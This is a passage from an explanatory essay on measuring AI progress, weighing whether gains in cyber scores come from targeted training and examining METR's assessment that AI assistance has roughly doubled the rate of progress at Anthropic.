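But nobody has published figures that link spending on cyber training to the rise in scores. The best related evidence is Epoch's finding of faster progress in programming and mathematics, which doesn't cover cybersecurity. General progress in programming could also have raised the scores, since a model that is better at reading code will find more faults in it. An attack also has many steps, so small gains at each step could make the success rate jump, as with long mathematical solutions.

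Developers could separate these causes by testing the same model before and after its cyber training. If most of the gain appeared after the training, the jump would come from effort on a neglected skill, but if it was already there, general ability would be the better explanation. It would also help to have a record of how many cyber tasks each company used and when it began to buy them.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

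The newest evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concerns a possible second acceleration. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's test scores, training compute and staffing, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

Researchers cited in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year and then gained about 29. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively estimated that help from AI systems explains about 80 per cent of the current acceleration,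 though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

This would be a marked change of rate in the most heavily funded part of the industry, but its size depends on the comparison. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Part of Anthropic's gain may be catching up. In August 2025 its best public model was 5.6 points behind GPT-5, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took the lead. Anthropic's public models gained 18 points over those ten months, compared with 12.5 for the overall record.

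In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the data from public models alone could also fit a one-off jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a few months of extra data can't settle the question, since a second jump would at first look much like a faster rate.

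The scores also cover mostly well-defined tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

If AI systems cause most of the acceleration, correcting for resources is harder, because the amount of research work at Anthropic would have risen greatly with little change in the number of staff. In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. Progress only doubled, so either the employees overestimated the benefit, or extra research work brings much lower returns when other resources, such as compute for experiments, don't grow with it.

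Correcting the trend for resources would require counting this AI labour as effort, along with the runtime compute that produces it. Outsiders can't do that yet, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).
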